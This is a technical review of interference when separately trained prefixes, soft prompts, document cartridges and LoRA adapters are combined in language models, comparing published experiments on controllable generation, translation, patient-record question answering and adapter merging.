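The negative prefix was by far the stronger of the two sentiment prefixes when used alone, but it lost the most when prefixes were combined. Most of the texts came out positive, which dilution in the softmax can't explain by itself, since dilution would only weaken the prefix's effect.

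The sample texts show a more general breakdown in the prefix models' output. One continuation of "The food", meant to be negative, reads "is about negative aspects, and about negative food." This resembles the descriptions that Huang and colleagues give the model along with a Prompt Gating module, such as "The following is about Mexican food." The prefix models probably received these descriptions too and copied them. If so, the cuisine scores may overstate how much control the prefixes kept, because a garbled sentence containing the words "Mexican food" can still pass as a text about Mexican food.

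Classifier scores can also be misleading because they don't always match human ratings. GeDi, a method that adjusts word probabilities during generation instead of adding modules, scored 99.5% on sentiment in the same experiment. Human raters gave its texts 1.67 out of 5 for sentiment, compared with 4.44 for Prompt Gating and 3.71 for Gu and colleagues' method. The raters did not score texts generated with ordinary prefixes.

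Gu and colleagues' method, the only jointly trained one in the comparison, still lost 16 points on average. All of its loss on sentiment came from positive texts. In Gu and colleagues' own experiments, it lost only about 3 points on sentiment compared with ordinary prefixes used alone. Huang and colleagues found the method sensitive to the mix of training data and to the weights used in the search, which may explain part of the difference.

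The 16-point loss is weak evidence about joint training in general. The shared space is built from texts with a single label each, so it includes no review labeled as both negative and about a Mexican restaurant. Yelp reviews do have both labels, and Huang and colleagues used them to train the reference prefixes for their layer-by-layer measure of interference. But they don't report the accuracy of those prefixes in their result tables, so the gap to joint training on this task is unknown.

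Adding tense as a third feature and keywords as a fourth made matters worse for ordinary prefixes:

| Features combined | Method | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Tense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prefixes | 47.5 | 69.1 | – |
| 3 | Prefixes | 44.9 | 54.4 | 24.5 |
| 4 | Prefixes | 37.3 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Prompt Gating | 84.8 | 75.0 | – |
| 3 | Prompt Gating | 76.9 | 62.7 | 62.2 |
| 4 | Prompt Gating | 75.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 |

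With four prefixes, even cuisine was at chance, which is 33% for three options. The tense scores are below 50% probably because the tagger can also label a sentence as having no clear tense, and broken sentences often have none. The table leaves out the keyword score and the overall average for four prefixes because the published numbers are inconsistent. The published average, 15.47, is lower than all four individual scores, and the published keyword score, 29.55, is exactly the mean of the other three.

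Huang and colleagues stress how little Prompt Gating lost when they added the fourth feature. It had lost more when they added the third, 8 points on sentiment and 12 on cuisine.

### What the translation ranking can show

The German-to-English experiment compares prefixes, adapters and LoRA modules of nearly equal size, all added to mBART, a multilingual version of BART. Besides the keyword and tense modules, Huang and colleagues trained a third module that used a French version of the sentence. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. The last column averages the losses on keywords and tense.

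| Module | Trained parameters | Keywords included (%) | BLEU | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0 | 32.7 | – |
| Prefix | 2.43 million | 85.3 → 7.5 | 36.7 → 0.4 | 58.8 |
| Parallel adapter | 2.33 million | 91.8 → 48.4 | 37.3 → 21.8 | 29.5 |
| LoRA | 2.51 million | 87.9 → 50.8 | 36.2 → 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Input-only prompt | 0.10 million | 74.9 → 64.6 | 35.4 → 34.2 | 5.2 |
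| Prompt Gating | 2.56 million | 89.9 → 85.3 | 37.1 → 36.8 | 1.4 |

The combined prefixes destroyed the translation. One output, "The subject of the report is the subject of the report," is grammatical but has little to do with the German text. This is consistent with the prefixes taking attention away from the source, though nobody measured the attention shares. Each prefix adds 33 positions to every attention sublayer, including those that attend to the German sentence, so two or three prefixes can easily add more positions than the sentence has words.

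Combined adapters and LoRA modules also made translation worse than using no module at all. Prefixes clearly did worst of the three, losing about twice as much as adapters. The order of adapters and LoRA modules is much less certain, because they differ by only 6 points and Huang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the type of module, since their LoRA modules sit only in the attention sublayers, while their adapters sit in the feed-forward sublayers as well. The LoRA updates were also added at full strength, and smaller merging coefficients might have reduced the damage.

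Input-only prompts lost little, partly because they had produced smaller gains to begin with. The keyword prompt had raised the inclusion rate by 24 points over the model with no module, and 14 of those points remained. The prompts are also far smaller than the other modules, but a module doesn't have to be small to lose little. Prompt Gating, which is slightly larger than the LoRA module, kept 34 of its 39 points.

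Some of the damage may come from the text in the input rather than the trained parameters. When a translation has to include particular keywords, the input must list them. Each Prompt Gating module trains with only its own description in the input, but at test time the descriptions for all the features appear together. With combined adapters, the model translated one sentence as "This tense and another room is completely burnt out", apparently taking "tense" from the description of the other feature. A better control would test each module alone with all the descriptions in the input.

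Huang and colleagues could easily have added a jointly trained comparison. They extracted the keywords and tense automatically from the English sentences, so every training pair already had both labels. Without that comparison, the ranking can't show how much joint training would have helped each type of module.

### Prompt Gating and its ablation

Huang and colleagues wanted a module that trains alone and still combines well. They had inferred from their faulty lower bound that limiting the size of a module's offsets would reduce interference. Prompt Gating works as follows:

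1. The input consists of the text, if there is any, a written description of each feature, and 100 trained vectors per module. Each description has its own position numbers starting from 1, so adding another doesn't shift them.
2. Every encoder layer first runs its ordinary attention sublayer over all these positions.
3. At the positions belonging to module $i$, the layer adds trained vectors $P_i$ to the attention output $A_i$ and multiplies each coordinate by a trained gate:

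$$\tilde A_i = \sigma(G_i) \odot (A_i + P_i)$$

4. The result goes into the feed-forward sublayer, and the process repeats in the next layer. The decoder, which writes the output, has no trained additions.

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps every gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If the attention output is 3, the trained addition is 1 and the gate is 0.25, the result is 0.25 × (3 + 1) = 1. Without the sigmoid, the gate could be 10, which would make the result 40. The text's own positions receive no direct addition, but they attend to the module's positions, so modules still compete for attention.

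Huang and colleagues then removed or moved parts of the design and tested pairs of modules on Yelp:

| Version | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.8 | 75.0 | 21.8 |
| No written descriptions of sentiment and cuisine | 83.6 | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| Gates without the sigmoid | 76.5 | 61.0 | 27.6 |
| Gates after the feed-forward sublayer | 56.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |

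The bound on the gates clearly helps, but it explains only part of the advantage over ordinary prefixes. The full method's sentiment accuracy was 37 points above that of combined prefixes, and removing the bound reduced this lead to 29 points. Those 29 points must come from other differences, such as where the vectors enter or how well each module works alone. On cuisine, however, the version without the bound was 8 points worse than ordinary prefixes.

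Moving the gates hurt performance much more than removing the bound. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gates belong right after the attention sublayer, where the modules have just interacted. But a feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately, so the modules can't mix again before a gate placed after it. Moving the gates may instead have produced modules that control the text poorly even when used alone. Control of cuisine fell to chance, which fits this explanation. The published ablation reports scores only for pairs of modules, so it can't separate interference from weak modules. Testing each version with a single module would settle the question.

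### Keeping modules apart, or training a connector

*Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used input-only prompts on GPT-2, attributes the loss to a mismatch between training and use. When one prompt follows another, the second attends to the first, which it never did in training, and its position numbers change. Swapping the order of the negative-sentiment and American-food prompts changed the scores by about 3 points, with each attribute scoring higher when its prompt was closer to the text. Qian and colleagues found that order had no effect with prefixes, as the attention formula predicts for trained keys and values.

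*Tailor* offers two remedies. The first needs no training. It uses a mask to stop the second prompt from attending to the first, and gives each prompt the position numbers it had in training. The second adds a connector, another prompt that follows the pair and is trained while the original two stay frozen. The connector's training texts each have only one label, so a classifier predicts the missing one.

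| Prompts on Yelp | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt alone | 93.8 | 83.9 | 88.8 |
| Two, simply concatenated | 87.9 | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Two, with mask and renumbering | 87.5 | 70.1 | 78.8 |
| Two, with trained connector | 93.0 | 81.3 | 87.2 |

The mask and renumbering recovered about a fifth of the average loss, so the mismatch Yang and colleagues describe explains only a small part of it. Even with these changes, the generated text still attends to both prompts, which share a softmax denominator. The connector recovered almost nine tenths of the loss. Modules can therefore work together unchanged if another part of the model is trained to reconcile them, though the connector also adds parameters and further training on the same features.

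The connector worked for a combination missing from its training data. When trained without positive reviews of Mexican food, it averaged 89.9% on that combination, compared with 91.6% when those reviews were included and 87.5% for the mask alone. It did less well when the features came from different sources, with film reviews for sentiment and news for topic. It averaged 61.4% in that case, slightly below the 63.4% of the mask alone. The guessed labels may be the cause, since a classifier trained on film reviews has to judge the sentiment of news.

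The training set-up is a more likely cause than size for the weakness of ordinary input-only prompts on Yelp, which Huang and colleagues attribute to having too few parameters. In the same experiment, Tailor's prompts were equally small but scored 81.9% on positive and 95.7% on negative sentiment when used alone, while the ordinary prompts were near chance. Huang and colleagues took Tailor's settings from its own paper.

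Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, went further and kept the prefixes in separate runs of the model. Each run produces a score for every possible next word, and the method adds the scores before choosing one. It also corrects for habits that a prefix picks up from its dataset. Up to 98% of the film reviews used to teach sentiment look like science or technology texts to a topic classifier, for example. A second, general prefix trained on the whole dataset captures such habits, and the method subtracts part of its scores:

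$$z_i = \alpha\, z_i^{\text{specific}} - (\alpha - 1)\, z_i^{\text{general}}, \qquad P(\text{next word}) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ contains the word scores for feature $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With three features, this method averaged 86.5%, close to the 87.0% of Gu and colleagues' jointly trained method and well above the 77.0% of concatenated prefixes. Sentiment fell only from 80.3% when controlled alone to 77.8% in combination, and topic rose from 86.5% to 88.0%.

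No attention layer processes these prefixes together, so the result suggests that separately trained prefixes contain most of what the combined task needs and that much of the loss arises when they are used in the same run of the model. However, subtracting general habits could also account for some of the improvement, and Ma and colleagues did not test the combination without that step. The method is also slower, because each feature needs two runs of the model for each word. Three features therefore need six runs, while concatenated prefixes need one.

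## Experiments with trained document prefixes

The experiments on sentiment and cuisine didn't show how large the gap is between separate and joint training. The gap is easier to measure with cartridges, because researchers can train them separately or jointly on the same single-document questions and test both sets in the same way.

### How a cartridge is trained

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, introduced the method. They first tried training a prefix to predict the document's own words. The prefix reproduced the document almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the keys and values the model computes when it reads the document itself. But the model then did poorly on other kinds of questions about the content. Their solution, *self-study*, uses the model to write its own training data:

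1. A program cuts the document into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens and puts one piece in the model's context.
2. The model receives a general instruction, such as to ask a question about the text or request a summary, and writes an opening message.
3. A second copy of the model, with the same piece in view, writes the reply.
4. The frozen model reads this conversation again with the cartridge in place of the piece. Training adjusts the cartridge's keys and values to bring the model's next-token probabilities closer to those it gives with the piece in view.

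If $Z$ is the cartridge, $c$ the piece of the document and $x$ the conversation, the loss is

$$L(Z) = \sum_{(x,\,c)} \sum_i D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\big\|\, p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.9 as the next word when the patient's record is in its context, but only 0.5 when the cartridge replaces the record. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, that position adds 0.37 to the loss. On LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records, training the cartridge to match these probabilities scored 3.7 points higher than ordinary next-token training on the same conversations.

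The starting values matter even more. Cartridges that started from random vectors scored 29.9% on LongHealth, while those that started from the keys and values of the document's first tokens scored 55.3%. The second method gives each cartridge its own copy of the start-of-text token, which normally appears only once, at the beginning of the input. Eyuboglu and colleagues keep that copy fixed because this makes training more stable.

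Nothing in this loss involves a second cartridge, or a question about anything other than the document.

### Two company reports at a time

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested pairs of such cartridges, although Hardalov and colleagues write that nobody had explicitly tested combining them. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained cartridges on the annual reports of AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, in four sizes from 512 to 4,096 positions, which gave six pairs at each size. A Llama model with 3 billion weights then answered questions that needed information from both reports in a pair.

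The model predicted the reference answers substantially better with the combined pairs of cartridges than with a single cartridge. It also did better with the pairs than with the text of the two reports, which had to be truncated because each is about 100,000 tokens long and the model accepts only 128,000.

The model can therefore draw on two separately trained cartridges at once, but the test doesn't measure how much it loses by doing so. A single cartridge lacks one of the two reports entirely, and the shortened text lacks more than a third of the material, so a pair could lose much of each cartridge's benefit and still beat both of these baselines. Measuring the gap to joint training would require a jointly trained pair, and measuring the retention drop would require asking questions about one report with and without the other cartridge. The test includes neither comparison.

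Log-perplexity is also a lenient measure. It is the average negative log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, and each token is scored given the correct tokens before it. An early mistake therefore can't lead to later ones, as it can when the model writes the answer itself.

### Twenty patient records

Hardalov and colleagues loaded up to 20 cartridges into Qwen3-8B, one for each LongHealth patient, and asked the model 400 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The table shows average accuracy over at least three runs.

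| Training | Only the right cartridge loaded (%) | All 20 loaded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each cartridge alone | 73.6 | 26.0 |
| Together, up to 10 active | 78.9 | 56.4 |
| Together, up to 20 active | 79.0 | 77.8 |

With no document loaded, the model scored 37.5%, so loading 20 separately trained cartridges, one of which held the answer, was worse than loading none. If the model had only failed to find the right record, its score should have stayed near 37.5%. The extra cartridges must also have made it miss questions that it could otherwise have guessed correctly.

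The retention drop for separate training splits into the same two parts as in the invented example used earlier to explain the measures:

$$73.6 - 26.0 = (73.6 - 77.8) + (77.8 - 26.0) = -4.2 + 51.8$$

The jointly trained cartridges did better with all 20 loaded than the separately trained ones did one at a time, so the first part is negative. Separate training therefore accounts for the whole drop in this test.

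Hardalov and colleagues call their joint method *mixed-visibility training*. For each training question, let $Z^*$ be the cartridge for the right patient and $S$ a random selection of the others. The model sees

$$\tilde Z = \begin{cases} Z^* & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ Z^* \cup S & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

The loss is the same as before, with $\tilde Z$ in place of $Z$. The target probabilities still come from the model reading a piece of the right record and nothing else. If another patient's cartridge shifts the answer, the loss rises, and training changes the keys and values of every visible cartridge, including the one that caused the shift.

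Cartridges trained with up to 10 active lost 22.5 points when all 20 were loaded, while those trained with up to 20 lost 1.2 points. The cause is unclear from this comparison because going from 10 cartridges to 20 simultaneously adds competing keys and start tokens and moves the question further from the beginning of the sequence.

Joint training also raised accuracy by about 5 points when only the right cartridge was loaded, possibly because each cartridge receives extra updates from questions about other patients.

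Two further tests used the cartridges trained with up to 20 active. In one, Hardalov and colleagues shuffled the order of the cartridges, and accuracy stayed at 77.8%. They conclude that attention over the cartridges does not depend on position, but the shuffle may not have been able to change the accuracy. A new order changes an attention head's output only if the system also gives the cartridges' keys new position numbers. Hardalov and colleagues describe renumbering the question's tokens but don't mention renumbering the cartridges' keys. If those keys keep their original numbers, shuffling leaves the model mathematically identical.

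The other, more informative test loaded random subsets of the cartridges and scored questions separately according to whether the right cartridge was present. Accuracy was 78–87% with the right cartridge and 27–31% without it. Each patient's information is therefore in that patient's own cartridge, and joint training has not spread it across the others. Accuracy without the right cartridge was also below the 37.5% for no document, so irrelevant cartridges still lower accuracy when the right one is missing. Mixed-visibility training never covers that case, because every training example includes the right cartridge.

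### Duplicated start tokens

Shepard repeated the basic experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and cartridges of 2,048 positions, also trained on LongHealth records, and looked for a mechanical cause. Joining eight cartridges produces a prefix with eight start-of-text tokens instead of one, so Shepard tested each combination twice, once unchanged and once with only the first start token kept. The losses are in percentage points relative to loading only the right cartridge.

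| Cartridges loaded | Loss | Loss without the extra start tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 26.25 | 12.5 |

On the 160-question test, accuracy was 60.0% with only the right cartridge and 32.5% with none. With eight cartridges joined unchanged, accuracy was about 33.8%, which is 42 fewer correct answers than with the right cartridge alone and a loss of nearly all the benefit. Removing the extra start tokens raised accuracy to 47.5%, which is 22 more correct answers and a little over half of the original benefit.

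The loss with two cartridges is too small to distinguish from chance, which fits the good results that Eyuboglu and colleagues got with pairs.

Two controls support the conclusion that the start tokens themselves were responsible. Deleting ordinary trained positions instead shortened the combined prefix by the same amount but had no effect. Deleting every start token, including the first, reduced accuracy to 10.6%, and the model chose the same option for all 160 questions. The model evidently needs one start token but is harmed by extra copies.

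The likely reason is that the start token is an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and in many models most of it goes to the first token. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a single start token. Eight copies with the same score would take 97%, cutting the share for all other tokens from 20% to 3%. Shepard's evidence is about accuracy rather than attention weights, so this explanation still needs a direct check.

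Duplicated start tokens need not be harmful if they are present in training. Hardalov and colleagues freeze the first position of every cartridge and keep all special tokens when they join the cartridges. Their jointly trained cartridges still reached 77.8% with 20 loaded, so training the other positions must have compensated for the copies. It is unknown how much the copies contributed to the 26.0% after separate training, but removing 19 of the 20 copies from that set would show this without any new training.

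The losses in the two studies are hard to compare directly because the models, cartridge sizes and scoring methods differ. Shepard compared the probabilities of the listed options, while Hardalov and colleagues let the model write up to 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning. A disturbance has more chances to affect a long answer, which may be one reason their separately trained cartridges scored lower than using no document.

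### Mixing in other patients' records

Shepard also tried to prepare cartridges to be loaded together, drawing 30% of each cartridge's training conversations from the records of either two or seven other patients. With eight cartridges loaded, the loss was 22.5 points in both versions, only six questions better than the 26.25 points without mixing. Hardalov and colleagues used other cartridges in a similar fraction of their examples, 25%, and almost eliminated the loss.

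The two procedures probably train different behaviour. Shepard describes changing where the conversations come from but does not mention loading other cartridges during training. If only patient A's cartridge is loaded while the target probabilities come from a model reading patient B's record, the loss falls when A's cartridge stores facts about B. That leaves less room for A's own record. It also trains A's keys to score highly on questions about B, when combining the cartridges requires them to score low on those questions.

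In mixed-visibility training, B's own cartridge is also present and can supply the answer, so the loss falls if A's keys score lower on questions about B.

If this reading is right, no cartridges were active together during Shepard's training, so the result is not a failed replication of joint training. It still shows that seeing other records' text is not enough. Shepard points out that the comparison between two and seven sources is inconclusive, because both versions scored 37.5% with eight cartridges, too close to the 32.5% scored with no cartridge.

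### Shifted positions and missing links

Loading more cartridges also moves the question further from most of them. The question starts right after position 585 when one 585-position cartridge is loaded, but Hardalov and colleagues number it from about 11,700 when 20 are loaded. This change in position alters the attention scores even if every trained vector stays the same.

An ordinary cache, unlike a trained prefix, consists of the keys and values that a model computes when it reads a text. *KV Packet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined the caches of documents that the model had read separately, and rotated the keys to match their new positions. The rotation corrects the positions exactly and needs almost no computation, but the model still did much worse with the combined caches than when it read all the documents together.

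Chen and colleagues suspected that the problem lay at the boundaries between documents, where each cache begins as if it were the start of a text. They trained eight vectors to go before every document and eight to go after it, using examples with several documents loaded together. Every document uses the same 16 vectors, so a new document needs no training of its own. In most of their tests, this brought the answers close to those from a full reading, although a gap remained for Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions.

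Some losses occur because the model processed the documents separately, not because of boundaries. When a model reads document B after document A, the keys and values it computes for B can reflect what A says. *Kamera* (2026) describes a test that isolates this effect. The model reads both texts in one pass, with correct positions and a normal beginning, but a mask stops B's tokens from attending to A's. This reproduced the loss from joining separate caches, so repairing start tokens could not have prevented it.

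Shepard reached a similar result by cutting texts into pieces, having the model read each piece alone, and joining the caches at their original positions with a single copy of the opening tokens. On questions that combine two facts from different paragraphs, accuracy was between 19.5% and 51.0%, depending on text length and set-up, compared with at least 98.5% when the model read everything in one pass.

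According to *Kamera*, combining the caches loses nothing on questions that need only one of the texts. This is true of the arithmetic but seems too strong as a claim about accuracy. In Shepard's experiment, letting the model see all the preceding text as it read each piece also improved answers to single-fact questions, by 3 to 51 points.

Missing links between cartridges can't explain much of the loss with patient cartridges, because each LongHealth question concerns a single patient. They would matter for the questions about two companies if the answer depended on how one report bears on the other, but, as Shepard notes, those questions seem mostly to ask for parallel facts, one from each report.

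The effect of shifted positions on trained cartridges is still unclear. Correcting positions isn't enough for ordinary caches, but a cartridge may be more sensitive to position because its keys were trained at one fixed distance from the question. Shepard lists position layout among the repairs that still need testing. One test would be to load only the right cartridge and give the question the position numbers it would have if 20 cartridges were loaded. Any drop in accuracy would come from position alone, because there would be no extra start tokens or competing keys.

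### One cartridge and an unrelated question

Separate training also doesn't train a cartridge to leave the model's behavior unchanged when its document is irrelevant, and this can be studied with a single cartridge. *Cartridges++* loaded one document's cartridge, with no second cartridge or extra start token, and gave the model general-knowledge questions and formatting instructions unrelated to the document. The model did worse than with nothing loaded, and worse than with the document's full text in its context. In some answers, it invented quotations from the document or cited it as the source.

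Self-study includes no general questions, and longer training did not solve the problem. Adding general questions to the training data did solve it. The target probabilities for these questions came from the frozen model without the cartridge. When the questions made up 1% of the training tokens, general knowledge and instruction following improved substantially. At 5%, the cartridge still answered questions about its own document roughly as well as before, but much larger fractions reduced that accuracy.

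This differs from Shepard's mixing in how the target is produced. The model that supplies the target has no document in its context, so the loss is lowest when the cartridge has no effect on the answer. In Shepard's mixing, that model had another patient's record in its context, so the cartridge had to supply facts from that record.

The tests in *Cartridges++* use one cartridge at a time, so they don't show whether cartridges trained this way combine better. General questions may be too easy as practice for combination, because a question about the capital of France looks nothing like a question about a patient, whereas questions about two patients may differ only in the name. But if the approach worked, people could prepare cartridges for combination without access to each other's documents.

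Poor selection and diluted attention are hard to separate, because one leads to the other. One could test their combined effect on the separately trained patient cartridges by subtracting a constant from the attention scores of all the irrelevant cartridges. If accuracy recovered, the main problem would be excess attention to the wrong records. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be shifted positions or duplicated start tokens. Results from mixed-visibility training can't separate these causes, because the cartridges are exposed to all of these conditions together.

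### Skills instead of documents

Separately trained modules can also combine without lowering average performance. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four prompts for a 4-billion-parameter model, one each for mathematics, code, science and following instructions. Each prompt had 256 vectors, inserted only at the input. It was trained on correct answers written by a version of the model specialised in that area by reinforcement learning.

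| Prompts loaded | Average over four tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| Only the one for the subject | 65.4 |
| All four | 67.8 |
| All four, trained without random text in front | 64.5 |

The average score rose when all four prompts were present, mainly because the science score went from 49.2% to 57.8%. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.5 points, so reasoning habits learned for one subject evidently helped with another. Patient records don't offer this benefit, because facts about one patient don't help answer questions about another. Some interference remained among the four prompts, since removing the mathematics prompt raised the code score by 1.9 points.

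The method also avoids some of the mechanical problems with cartridges, because the four prompts go into a single message after one start token and the model computes their keys and values in one pass. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sentiment and cuisine prompts in *Tailor* also entered only at the input and lost about 13 points when simply concatenated.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a small change in training. In half of the examples, Zhang and colleagues placed 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text, taken from other questions in the same subject, before the prompt. This trained each prompt at different positions and after different content, and it raised the combined average by 3.3 points. Each prompt was still trained without the others, so separate training may be able to provide some of the benefit of joint training.

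Zhang and colleagues also trained each new prompt with the actual earlier prompts loaded but frozen, for the same number of steps, which worked less well in this case. The final average was 65.2%, and the score for following instructions, the first skill added, was 61.4% instead of 68.4%. The earlier prompts could not adapt to the new one, and each new prompt trained with only one fixed set of earlier prompts. In mixed-visibility training, every visible cartridge adapts, and the set of visible cartridges changes from one example to the next.

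## Tests on merged LoRA adapters

People who merge public LoRA modules usually have only the finished weights, so they can't compare separate and joint training as researchers did with cartridges. Aharon and colleagues added four public modules, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the result on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems). The table shows the percentage of problems solved. TIES and DARE are merging rules explained below.

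| Merge | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Plain sum | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Sum of halved updates | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |

The plain sum lowered scores by about 10 points on GSM8K and 18 on HumanEval. Halving every update brought the GSM8K score back to that of the model with no module and recovered most of the loss on HumanEval. The differences on MATH-500 are within sampling error.

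The modules' individual effects are enough to explain the loss on GSM8K, without any interaction between them. Used alone, the general-language module lowered the score by 5.3 points, the mathematics module by 4.7 and the code module by 2.2, while the medical module raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the plain sum of the modules lost, though sampling error makes that total uncertain by several points. In a second test, on Mistral-7B with two other modules, the separate effects added up to a loss of 10.4 points but the plain sum lost only 5.1, so the interaction, if anything, helped.

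On its own, the code module scored 59.8% on HumanEval, and adding the other three modules lowered its score by about 15 points. We can't tell how much of this drop was direct harm without HumanEval scores for those three modules on their own.

The recovery on GSM8K is also weak evidence that the merged model kept what the modules had learned. No module clearly improved GSM8K by itself, so shrinking all four updates to zero would have restored the score just as well. The test measures damage to what the base model could already do.

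### Checking the modules before merging

Aharon and colleagues first screened the modules with two checks. The base model named in a module's configuration file had to match the model under test exactly, and the size of the weight update had to exceed 1.0. They measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $BA$, including its scaling factor.

Two candidates failed. One was the nearly empty module, with an update of size 0.02. The makers of the other had listed it for Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3. In a later run, the four approved modules scored 61.5% on GSM8K, a loss of 9.2 points. Replacing the code and medical modules with the two defective ones increased the loss to 21.7 points. The module for the wrong model was responsible. Adding it alone to the approved four lowered the score by 23.4 points, while adding only the nearly empty one changed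 it by 0.3.

Aharon and colleagues attribute this damage to the mismatch between models. It could also come from the size of that module's update, which was 46, compared with 16.6 for the mathematics module and less than 2 for the other three. Scaling that update down to 16.6 before merging would help separate the two explanations.

Of 80 modules found by searching for two popular base models, only 6 passed both checks. Many of the rest probably work well on the model their makers intended, but a merging experiment that takes its modules from search results could easily include some of them. Testing a module on a few prompts does not reliably reveal that it was made for a different model. On ten short prompts, the module for the wrong model changed the next-token probabilities by about as much as a legitimate module does.

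### Shrinking, matching signs and random dropping

Each merging rule alters a different feature of the updates, so the rules can serve as rough tests of what causes the damage. Halving the updates changes their size but not their directions, and its success on GSM8K suggests that the plain sum moved the weights too far. If damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, as the quadratic approximation implies, halving should reduce a loss of 10.4 points to 2.6. The observed loss was 0.2 points, with a standard error of nearly 2, which is compatible with that prediction.

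Distance was also the better predictor in Moayedikia's experiment with fully fine-tuned BERT models. The experiment covered five pairs of tasks, four merging rules and two merging weights, which gave 80 evaluations for each of three seeds. Moayedikia ranked the merges by the actual rise in loss and compared that order with two predictions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.39 for squared distance from the single-task model and 0.30 for the curvature-weighted distance. Moayedikia estimated the curvature from the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, which may be too crude a substitute for the true curvature.

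Much of the 0.39 correlation comes from the difference between the two merging weights, 0.5 and 1. The correlation for plain distance was 0.28 among merges at weight 0.5 and 0.22 among merges at weight 1. Distance therefore helps predict that merging at full strength does more harm than merging at half strength, but it poorly predicts which tasks will merge well.

TIES addresses the possibility that modules cancel each other by changing the same weight in opposite directions. It works in three steps:

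1. In each update, keep the largest entries (here half of them) and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up what remains across the modules and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values that have this sign.

If three modules change a weight by 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, the total is positive, so TIES discards −0.5 and averages the other two, changing the weight by 0.4. If they change it by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, there is no conflict, but TIES still averages them and changes the weight by 0.4 instead of their sum, 1.2. TIES therefore shrinks the merged update as well as removing conflicts. Its 71.2% on GSM8K is not evidence that opposite signs caused the damage, because halving the updates did equally well within sampling error and left every conflict in place.

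Other comparisons suggest that handling opposite signs separately adds little once the overall scale is right. In *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression*, Lee, Jeong and Yoon tested a scaled sum and TIES, tuning the overall scale of each on validation data. On twenty vision tasks, the scaled sum kept 77.2% of the individual modules' performance and TIES kept 77.3%. On six language tasks with Llama-3 8B, the figures were 90.9% and 90.8%.

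DARE sets a random share of the entries in the updates to zero, on the theory that most entries are redundant and only interfere with each other. It scales up the rest to keep the expected value the same. When half are dropped, an entry of 0.2 becomes either 0 or 0.4. DARE scored slightly above the plain sum in the main GSM8K test and slightly below it in a later run, so it had no consistent effect. Losing half the entries evidently does little harm, but dropping them at random does not remove the cause of the damage.

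In this example, the expected square of the entry rises from 0.04 to 0.08, so the update becomes longer. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, randomly dropping entries and enlarging the rest increases, on average, the part of the interference functional that comes from the other tasks' updates, whereas Moayedikia suggests that random dropping reduces it. The increase occurs because the expected update stays the same, and the random variation around it can only add to the curvature-weighted length.

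### Overlapping directions

Another common explanation is that updates interfere when they use the same directions. To test it, Aharon and colleagues added the modules one by one and removed from each new update the part that lay in output directions already in use:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} - U U^\top \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the outputs of all the earlier updates. If those updates affect only the first output coordinate, and a new update would produce $(3,4)$ for some input, the method removes the 3 and leaves $(0,4)$. The method raised the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 63.5%, a gain within sampling error, and left the HumanEval score unchanged.

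Overlap in the outputs therefore explains little of the damage in this case. Even with the projection, every module can still respond to inputs that its training did not cover. Zhang and Zhou's starting values for $A$ reduced this problem.

In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) expected updates at nearly right angles to add with little loss. They trained rank-4 LoRA modules for GPT-2 Small (117 million weights) on questions about mathematics, medicine and finance. They compared the sum of two modules with one module trained on the pooled data. In the table, a cosine of 0 means a right angle, and a rise in perplexity means worse predictions.

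| Modules added | Average cosine | Perplexity compared with pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 0.051 | −9.1% |
| Mathematics and finance | 0.058 | +4.5% |
| Finance and medicine | 0.071 | +27.6% |

The sum of all three modules had a perplexity 49.7% higher than pooled training. The updates in each pair are within about four degrees of a right angle, but the merged pairs range from a gain to a substantial loss, so nearly perpendicular updates don't guarantee a good merge. The gain for mathematics and medicine is doubtful because the pooled module had a perplexity of 483 on those subjects, which suggests a poor training run.

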